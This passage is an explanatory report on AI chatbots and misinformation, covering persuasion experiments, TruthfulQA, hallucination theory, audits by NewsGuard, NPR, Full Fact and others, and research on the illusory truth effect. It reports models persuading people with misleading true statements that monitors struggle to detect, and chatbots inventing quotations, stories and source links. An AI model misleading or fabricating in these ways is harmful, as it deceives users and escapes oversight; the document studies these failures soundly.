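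The label for misleading statements is also unreliable. Two of the researchers independently labelled a set of conversations, and their agreement on misleading statements had a kappa of only 0.36, the lowest of any category. Agreement between GPT-5.5 and the human labellers was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. If each researcher had called 37 percent of conversations misleading, a kappa of 0.36 would mean that they disagreed on about three conversations in ten. With that much disagreement, a different labeller could easily find several times as many cases of pure paltering, or almost none.

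Jones and colleagues found that models' odds of persuading people were about 1.5 times as high in conversations where the models made misleading statements. The link remained after they controlled for the models' other tactics, but it disappeared when they looked only at the first message, where flattery did predict success. Misleading statements may therefore help models persuade, or models may make more of them when they are already succeeding.

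If trained readers can't agree on which true statements are misleading, we can't expect a company's automated monitor or an ordinary user to catch them reliably. A checker can look for evidence against a false statement, but to spot a misleading one, it has to know what the speaker left out and how much that would have mattered to the listener.

### Corrections and willingness to post

The gains in belief were easy to reverse. Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory later learned that the model might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

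In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower. So the corrective conversation didn't simply reverse the effect of the first one.

These conditions were very favourable for a correction. Participants received it within minutes, along with a warning that the first model had probably misled them, and the corrector could see every claim that model had made. Outside an experiment, nobody else may know that the conversation took place. GPT-4o's instructions also covered only false claims, and rebutting those would do little to weaken an argument built from selected true ones.

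In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

Arguments for the theory had a much smaller effect. The proportion of people willing to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 points with Grok, though both increases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gemini had no reliable effect. The proportion fell by 20.8 points after conversations with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory. In conversations where the models followed instructions, arguments against the theory changed willingness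 to share the post about three times as much as arguments for it.

Changes in belief can't explain this difference, because the arguments moved belief by nearly the same amount in both directions. The difference appeared even among people whose belief hadn't moved in the direction the model argued. The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. A conversation might then make someone privately more sympathetic to a theory without making them willing to defend it publicly.

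The participants didn't publish anything, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to encourage people to spread conspiracy theories. The researchers cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share predicted real sharing fairly well. But the participants were uncertain people writing on their own, and committed believers may worry less about being wrong in public. A propagandist with a model and a set of accounts can also publish the posts directly, without first persuading anyone to share them.

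## Tests built on falsehoods already in circulation

People also get falsehoods from chatbots without asking for them, for example when they check whether something they saw online is true. Several organisations test for this by asking chatbots about false claims that are already spreading. By 2026, the chatbots rejected most of these claims, but they did better on those a fact-checker had already covered.

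### How imitation produces common falsehoods

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it also learns the falsehoods they repeat. Suppose 60 of every 100 sentences about breaking a mirror in a model's training text say it brings seven years of bad luck, and the other 40 mention only broken glass. The model should then give the superstition a probability of about 60 percent. If its operator sets it to always choose the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, it will give the superstition in every answer.

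Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors "imitative falsehoods" in *TruthfulQA* and wrote 817 questions to provoke them, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, it answered that they may develop arthritis.

To make the test hard, the team wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered truthfully 94 percent of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did so 58 percent of the time. That figure makes the model look better than it was, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21 percent of GPT-3's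 answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The small model apparently hadn't learned the superstition well enough to repeat it. Odd wording might also have caused the large models' errors, since the team had filtered the questions against one of them. But larger models did better when the team asked about ordinary facts in the same sentence forms, so the misconceptions themselves are the more likely cause.

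Lin, Hilton and Evans later added results for newer models, including one that could search the web and one trained further using human feedback. These models did better, but still far worse than the human participant. A high score today would mean less than it would have in 2021, because the questions and reference answers are public and newer models may have learned them. Many of the misconceptions are also old and widely rebutted online.

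### Why rarely stated facts produce invented falsehoods

Invented falsehoods tend to involve facts that appear rarely or never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays that appear only once in that text builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 million times. Of these mentions, 80 million are of well-known people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 20 million are of people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, the next mention from the same sources would have about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new to the text. If a model gets questions in the same proportions, about one in five will be about such a person, and the model can only guess among 365 dates.

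Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit that holds with at least 99 percent probability:

share of wrong answers ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of mentions that are one-offs, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of mentions, and δ again measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. In the example, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so if δ is negligible, at least 18 percent of the answers will be wrong. The same model would hardly ever miss Einstein's birthday.

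The limit applies to a model after its initial training. A chatbot can do better by looking the date up or admitting that it doesn't know. When it does neither, its mistakes can cost users money. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented court cases. Nobody could have put those cases on a list of known falsehoods beforehand, so a test built from such a list can't measure how often a model makes things up.

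### The NewsGuard audits

NewsGuard builds its tests from falsehoods in the news. In each round of its AI False Claims Monitor, it tests every chatbot on ten false claims. It uses a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt for each claim, so each chatbot gives 30 answers.

| Round | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
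| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rise from 18 to 35 percent in the year to August 2025. But the rate was 20 percent in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), so a comparison made a month earlier would have shown a rise of 2 points. The rate for January 2026 was just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but the public summary of that round doesn't give a rate.

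Swings of this size are to be expected when each test uses ten new claims, because many chatbots can get the same claim wrong. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. No such flight had taken place, but six said one had. The claim was six days old, and two established news outlets, The Telegraph and News.com.au, had carried it.

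Results for single chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, The Decoder reported, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10 percent of its answers, Gemini in 17 percent, ChatGPT in 40 percent and Inflection's Pi in 57 percent. Claude's 10 percent is 3 answers out of 30, only two fewer than Gemini. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier but now repeated 14 of 30, a difference large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

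### How much of the rise came from fewer refusals

In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts. A year later they declined none, which NewsGuard links to their new ability to search the web. A chatbot that gives no answer can't repeat a falsehood, so the share of prompts that led to a repeated falsehood would have gone up even if the answers had been just as reliable as before.

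In 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated the falsehood in 18 of those answers, or 26 percent. If they had also answered the other 31 and repeated the falsehood at the same rate, the 2024 figure would have been 26 percent of all prompts instead of 18. On that assumption, fewer refusals explain 8 points of the 17-point rise, or about half.

The real share could well be larger, because the chatbots probably declined the harder prompts, such as those about events after their training ended. If they would have repeated the falsehood for 55 percent of the prompts they declined, fewer refusals would explain all of it.

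Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) also gave a broader failure rate that includes refusals, which fell from 49 to 35 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose giving a point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, the chatbots would have scored nearly the same in both years, with 33 points per 100 prompts in 2024 (51 minus 18) and 30 in 2025 (65 minus 35). A heavier penalty would put 2024 clearly ahead.

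### A commercial interest and a lower estimate

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sources and promotes its data as a safeguard for AI models. High failure rates are good for that business, which is a reason to look for tests by others, though it doesn't make the rates wrong. The cargo plane claim also shows a limit of the ratings. NewsGuard gives News.com.au its top score of 100, so a chatbot that relied only on highly rated sources could still have repeated the claim.

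In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network in 33 percent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from later that year, found a rate of 5 percent. Its researchers entered 13 prompts into each of four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

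The two percentages conflict less than they appear to. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the researchers collected all the answers on a single day. Easier questions and a stricter definition of repeating a claim would both lower the rate.

More usefully, the study found that the chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when prompted about a narrow detail that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, a gap researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searches for such a detail may find only the propagandists' version, whether or not they planted it for chatbots to find.

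### Chatbots compared with search engines

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which can also spread falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from the American radio network NPR, compares the two. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, but no malicious requests. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

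The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and left the falsehood unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15 percent), where the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. This standard was generous to search engines, since a page passed if it had one good link among several bad ones. But all 300 results depend on the same 15 narratives, and two or three narratives could account for much of the difference between chatbots and search engines.

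About 30 of the chatbot answers were neither debunks nor complete failures. For example, Meta AI cited the French magazine *Le Point* for a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine never published it. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. If these answers count as failures, the chatbots' failure rate rises from 7 to about 25 percent.

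The summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed. (Google's summaries also contain claims that their cited pages don't support, about one in nine by the count that NPR quotes.)

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the failed answers included useful context and links. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the results as an error rate for Google's users in general. But people who have just seen the monastery story may ask this kind of question, and the test gives some indication of the answers they would read.

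The companies' response makes the test harder to repeat. Google had already updated some of its answers, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft. A second test with the same questions would probably find fewer failures, even if the systems handled other falsehoods no better than before.

### Before and after a fact-check

The British charity Full Fact has been testing whether publishing a correction improves chatbots' answers. Since February 2026, its reporters have put neutral questions about claims they are checking to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, once just before publishing their article and again when it is online. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, most about pictures and videos. Full Fact lists the errors but not the number of questions it asked, so the results don't give an error rate.

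Of the 39 errors on the list, models made 33 before the relevant fact-check was published and 6 after. In five of those six, a model repeated its earlier mistake. One, for example, still treated an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission. In the sixth, Grok made a new error. It had earlier invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and after the fact-check it dropped the quotation but denied that he was mayor.

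Some of the improvement may have come from other outlets' coverage or from chance variation between answers. But in several cases the corrected answer cited Full Fact's article, which is fairly direct evidence that the article led to the correction.

Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so Google's test can't show how the website would have answered earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three models, also made mistakes on seven of the claims before publication. OpenAI raised a more serious objection to the prompts, which contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. A model that can't open a picture has little information for checking a claim about it.

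*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, covers more claims. The team questioned four models about 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models correctly rejected the fabrication in 81 percent of the answers and repeated it in 3 percent. The other 16 percent would have left a reader unable to tell whether the claim was true.

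The models rejected a fabrication 93 percent of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76 percent of the time when none had. These figures imply that fact-checkers had debunked about 19 of the 63 fabrications.

The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely, and such claims also attract news reports and official denials that a model can learn from. Wack and colleagues did find some evidence that fact-checks themselves matter, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. When a correction had appeared before a model's training ended, the model's answers tended to echo the correction's particular vocabulary.

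In 2021, a falsehood's popularity made a model more likely to repeat it. Popular falsehoods also attract corrections, which a chatbot with post-training and web search can now use. But even these falsehoods have no rebuttal when they begin to spread, and they may reach most of their audience before one appears. A falsehood that a chatbot invents may never be corrected, because fact-checkers don't see what it writes to one person.

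### Why these rates don't describe ordinary answers

The audit behind NewsGuard's 35 percent, like the test of Le Chat, asked only about false claims, so it did not measure how often chatbots are wrong in general. Journalists have often read the audits that way. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025), a Euronews article, reported the 35 percent under a headline stating that "1 in 3 AI answers are false".

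The false share of all answers depends on how often people ask about such claims:

false share of all answers = q × f + (1 − q) × e

where q is the share of questions that concern a falsehood in circulation, f is the failure rate on those questions, and e is the error rate on everything else. If q were 1 percent, f 35 percent and e 5 percent, the total would be 5.3 percent. Halving f would lower it only to 5.1 percent, while halving e would lower it to 2.8 percent. These values are made up, because nobody outside the companies knows q. Unless it is large, an audit of circulating falsehoods reveals little about ordinary answers.

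Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of questions determines the accuracy rate, because it compares the same chatbots on questions with and without false details. In February 2026, the researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in six regions and put them to six chatbots, which got 1,497 of 12,600 answers wrong, or 12 percent. For four days, the researchers also asked four of the chatbots altered versions of the American and Canadian questions, each containing one false detail. Accuracy was between 88 and 96 percent on the unaltered questions, but on the altered ones it was 70 percent for Grok 4 and 19 percent for GPT-5.

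A model could notice the false detail and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59 percent and still did best. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford article, attributes Grok's result to its search, which often found the right facts anyway. Because the researchers invented the false details, no fact-checker could have covered them.

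Propaganda played no part in most of the errors on the unaltered questions. In about 39 percent of them, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in another 33 percent it answered from a page about something slightly different. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10 percent after finding an English-language page that gave 10 to 12 percent.

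Chatbots made errors at a similar rate when asked how to vote. In October 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

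### The broadcasters' test of ordinary news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found a higher rate than NewsGuard's even though it used ordinary questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists reviewed every answer, according to Radiodays Europe.

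The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, and 20 percent had invented details or outdated information. Only the 20 percent figure resembles a measure of falsehood, and it counts answers rather than claims. An answer with nine correct claims and one outdated one would still be included in that 20 percent.

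The broadcasters have a stake in the results too, since chatbots are reusing their journalism, and EBU (2025) says its members are pressing regulators to act. But the EBU and BBC also reported an improvement in the chatbots' answers. On the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. The EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further international round appears to have followed by December 2026.

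The ranking of chatbots depends on the test. Gemini had the second-lowest failure rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit but did worst in the broadcasters' test, mostly because of poor sourcing. Claude did best in the NewsGuard audit, but its answers to the voting questions of October 2026 were wrong or out of date a third of the time. The companies had updated their models between tests, which may explain part of the difference. But a chatbot that reliably rejects propaganda also won't necessarily find the current voter registration deadline in Michigan.

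### Who chooses the falsehoods

Even tests made entirely of political falsehoods can give different results depending on which ones they include. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* presents a test by Just Facts, an American research group that wanted to compare falsehoods from the political left and right. The group wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, put them to paid versions of four chatbots and counted 74 wrong answers out of 400.

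Just Facts reports a percentage for each side, and those percentages fit the total only if 67 questions were about falsehoods from the left and 33 about falsehoods from the right. The table shows the number of wrong answers this split implies, and the number if the split were reversed and the chatbots' error rates stayed the same.

| Chatbot | Left (67 questions) | Right (33 questions) | Total | Total with proportions reversed |
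|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 2 | 19 | 12 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Grok | 11 | 9 | 20 | 24 |
| Claude | 13 | 3 | 16 | 12 |

Grok looks about as accurate as ChatGPT on the questions that Just Facts chose, but it would have made twice as many errors if the proportions had been reversed. The comparison between left and right is also less reliable than it looks from the percentages, because only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant.

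The wording of the questions matters as much as their mix. One question asked what portion of American households with children have at least one child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". All four chatbots correctly answered less than 1 percent. The answer would be higher for hunger at any time in the year, and either figure could be misleading in a debate about child poverty. Just Facts counts the question as a test of a left-wing falsehood because politicians and news outlets have overstated the rate, but another author could have used the same statistics to write a question about people who understate the problem.

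Just Facts also asked the chatbots for their sources and found invented falsehoods that its questions weren't designed to detect. Of the 419 sources the chatbots gave, 86 were web addresses with no trace in Google or the Internet Archive. By comparison, 74 answers were wrong. Some of those addresses accompanied correct answers, since more than half of the sources were invalid but fewer than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

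## What false and misleading claims do to audiences

Chatbot tests count a repeated falsehood as a failure whether or not the person asking already believed it. In the GPT-2 study, the debater judged three of the seven false claims to be common in public debate, so the harm from repeating them depends on what people would have believed without the model. Some researchers argue that anyone who wants falsehoods can find plenty elsewhere, so a model repeating them makes little difference. Others cite experiments in which a claim seems truer to people just because they have seen it before.

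### The case that another copy adds little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume and supply hardly matters. Falsehoods were easy to write and free to read before language models existed, and many of those online go unnoticed. More falsehoods would spread only if many people wanted misinformation and couldn't find it, which seems unlikely. Attention is also finite, so a new falsehood has to compete with everything else people could be reading. On this view, the hard part of propaganda is reaching people, and language models don't make that easier by generating text.

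*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that found misinformation to be a small part of what most Americans see. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and fake news sites made up 0.1 percent of Americans' media diet, counting television. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious sites. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

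If a falsehood mostly reaches people who went looking for it, many of them probably believed something similar already, so a model that repeats it to them adds very little to what they believe.

Most of these studies classify whole websites, because nobody can check every article. They miss a misleading story in a respected newspaper and count a true story on a disreputable site as misinformation. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this and describe mainstream media as a key route by which politicians' false claims reach large audiences. Nearly all the data comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, partly because platforms put less effort into moderating it there.

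### Replies to the sceptics

The 2024 elections went largely as the sceptics expected. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI. They also cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

The effects of adverts are a poor guide to the effects of conversations, though. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as "entirely speculative". Since then, short conversations with models have moved British adults' opinions by about 9 points on average. Those adults had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start talking to a model.

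The argument about reach doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot whether flu vaccines are dangerous, because the answer reaches that person directly. Simon, Altay and Mercier left chatbots' wrong answers out of their analysis because they saw no clear way for these errors to spread and pose a significant risk to society. But a wrong answer about a vaccine can harm the person who asked, even if they never pass it on.

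Other researchers dispute the sceptics' premises. A 2024 commentary in *Nature*, cited by Scientific American, called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation isn't rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour.

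Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation shapes which false beliefs people adopt, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but they don't think it follows that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, mistrust and polarisation come first and make such claims appealing. If so, a mistrustful person who never heard GPT-2's flu claim might find another reason to skip the injection.

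Experiments can partly test how false claims affect people, because researchers decide at random who sees them. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022) reports that false news about COVID-19 vaccines didn't lower people's intention to get vaccinated, whether they saw it once or several times, possibly because most participants had already made up their minds. In its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), the American Psychological Association concludes from a wider set of experiments that the average effect on intentions is small. A small effect can still matter if enough people see the claim.

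### Repetition makes claims seem truer

Repetition can make even a familiar falsehood seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, although they have learned nothing more about them. The leading explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

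*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with disappointing results that were probably missing. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the ratings for repeated statements would be higher than the average rating for new ones, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. For headlines, the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations, or about 57 percent, perhaps because people are more cautious about news on social media.

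Repeating the gist of a statement in different words made it seem true at least as effectively as repeating it exactly. This matters because language models can word the same claim in thousands of ways. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect of repetition at every interval tested, from immediately afterwards to a month later.

People may have seen a common falsehood dozens of times, but most experiments on repeated claims use three repetitions or fewer. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated claims up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. The increases must eventually shrink because a rating scale has a maximum, so the hundredth encounter with a claim probably raises its perceived truth less than the second encounter does.

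### Implausible claims

Results conflict on whether repeating a very implausible claim makes it seem truer. Some experiments found no reliable effect, while others found that repetition made even absurd statements seem slightly truer. One reason may be that nearly everyone rates such claims near the bottom of the scale, where a small effect is hard to detect.

An earlier study found that repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy claims, but its trivia was more believable to begin with. To account for this, Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, paired 36 conspiracy claims with 36 false trivia statements that people had found about equally believable in earlier tests. For example, the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control experiments had an average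 rating of 1.62 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). It was paired with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land, which had an average rating of 1.65.

In the experiment, 296 American adults rated how interesting half of the statements were and then judged the truth of all 72. One repetition raised the average truth rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy claims and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. The difference between those increases wasn't statistically significant, but the study had only a 41 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, so the effect of repetition could still be somewhat weaker for conspiracy claims.

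On a scale from 0 to 100, repeating a conspiracy claim once would raise its truth rating by 1.6 points. People still rated the repeated claims as more false than true on average, so a single repetition convinces few people.

### What weakens the effect

Warning people in advance that some statements may be false made no reliable difference in the studies that Ye and colleagues combined. Asking them to judge each statement's truth when they first read it reduced the effect to 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task.

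The effect reversed when people saw signs that a particular statement was false, such as an unreliable source, a phrase like "it is unlikely that", or a later correction. They then believed the repeated statements less than new ones. Simple labels seemed to do less, though that result rests on only five measurements. A chatbot that mentions the flu claim to debunk it therefore probably doesn't strengthen people's belief in it, but one that repeats it without comment might.

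Simon and Altay doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. They cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements raised belief in them among Republicans but lowered it among Democrats, and other work in which the effect disappeared when people distrusted the source. Distrust may well protect readers from a propaganda site they recognise, but it offers less protection from a chatbot they consult because they trust its answers.

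### A simple model of added harm

Both sides of this argument can be put into one formula, which estimates how much extra belief in falsehoods a model's output creates:

added belief = N × k × (d − a)

Here N is the number of people reached, k is the number of false claims each person sees, d is the average change in belief per claim, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a is the change that would have happened anyway.

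The flu claim is the example of a common falsehood. The example of an invented one is a study, made up by a chatbot, that links a heart drug to blindness. This second example and all the numbers in the table are hypothetical.

| Quantity | Common falsehood | Invented falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims each person sees (k) | 1 | 1 |
| Change in belief per claim (d) | 2 points | 10 points |
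| Change that would have happened anyway (a) | 1.2 points | 0 points |
| Added belief | 800,000 points | 10,000 points |

The 2 points for the flu claim are close to what Bowes and Fazio found for one repetition. The example assumes that 60 percent of these people would have come across the claim elsewhere, so 1.2 of the 2 points would have occurred without the chatbot. Nobody would have heard of the drug study without the chatbot, so all of its effect is new. But the study reaches few people, because a model that guesses tends to invent something different each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for one birthday.

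The flu claim adds less than a tenth as much belief per person as the invented claim, but 80 times as much in total because it reaches far more people. The invented claim would match that total if it reached 80,000 people. If a propagandist spread it to the full million, it would add 10 million points, over 12 times as much as the flu claim.

The sceptics, in effect, argue that a is nearly as large as d for common falsehoods. If everyone in the example would have come across the flu claim anyway, a would be 2 points and the model would have no additional effect, however many people it reached.

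But a can also be negative. Someone who asks a chatbot about the flu vaccine might otherwise have found a fact-check that lowered their belief in the false claim by 5 points. The chatbot's error then leaves them 7 points further from the truth than they would have been, instead of 2. Chatbots reject falsehoods more often when a fact-checker has covered them, which reduces k, but the errors they still make do more harm to people who would otherwise have read the fact-check.

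The formula gives all belief equal weight, even though some of it does more harm. Fifty people who each become 1 point more suspicious of a vaccine will probably behave as before, while one person who becomes 50 points more suspicious may refuse it. Budak and colleagues similarly recommend measuring exposure among the heaviest consumers of false content, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. A full estimate would also have to account for what people do with a belief, because a false claim about a heart drug is more likely to kill someone than one about hurricanes.

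### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made a similar calculation with real data on COVID-19 vaccine stories. They multiplied how persuasive each story was by how many people saw it.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered their intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, the researchers tested 90 widely shared articles on another 10,122 people. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers accounted for that, whether the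 headline was false made no significant difference.

Testing every story this way would have been impractical, so the team used language-processing software and ratings from ordinary people to predict the effect of 13,206 links from the first three months of 2021, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the link's views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion total views, or 0.3 percent.

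The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. By the estimates in CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, while flagged ones lowered them by 0.05, a 46-fold difference. The smaller figure is easy to check roughly, because Facebook had about 233 million American users:

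8.7 million views ÷ 233 million users × 1.5 points ≈ 0.056 points per user

One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The story was factual, and its text stated that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook probably read only the headline. The story would have needed to lower vaccination intentions by only 0.24 points per view to do as much damage as all the flagged links combined.

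These estimates rely on what people said they intended to do, and on extrapolating from 130 tested items to a hundred times as many. Allen and her colleagues suggest that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content. That is fewer than the 5.4 million implied by a 2.3-point drop among 233 million users, presumably because many people who intend to get vaccinated never do. The data left out videos, photos and posts without links, so the total effect could have been larger.

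The results are consistent with fact-checking having been useful. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, which is part of the reason they had so few views. Without that policy, the gap between the two kinds of content would probably have been smaller.

### Why the false share is a poor measure of risk

If Facebook had removed every flagged link, it would have prevented only about 2 percent of the estimated effect (0.05 of 2.33 points). Judging the platform by its share of flagged falsehoods would therefore miss nearly all the harm.

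The share of a language model's claims that are false has the same weakness. It affects how many false claims each person sees, but it doesn't measure how many people read them or how much those people believe them. A model that got a tenth of its claims wrong could do little damage if the errors were about trivia, and far less than a model that wrote true but misleading headlines like the *Tribune*'s.

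The problem extends beyond vaccines. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on the most popular Facebook story in the lead-up to the 2020 US election, about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Trump. The story was real, but its headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

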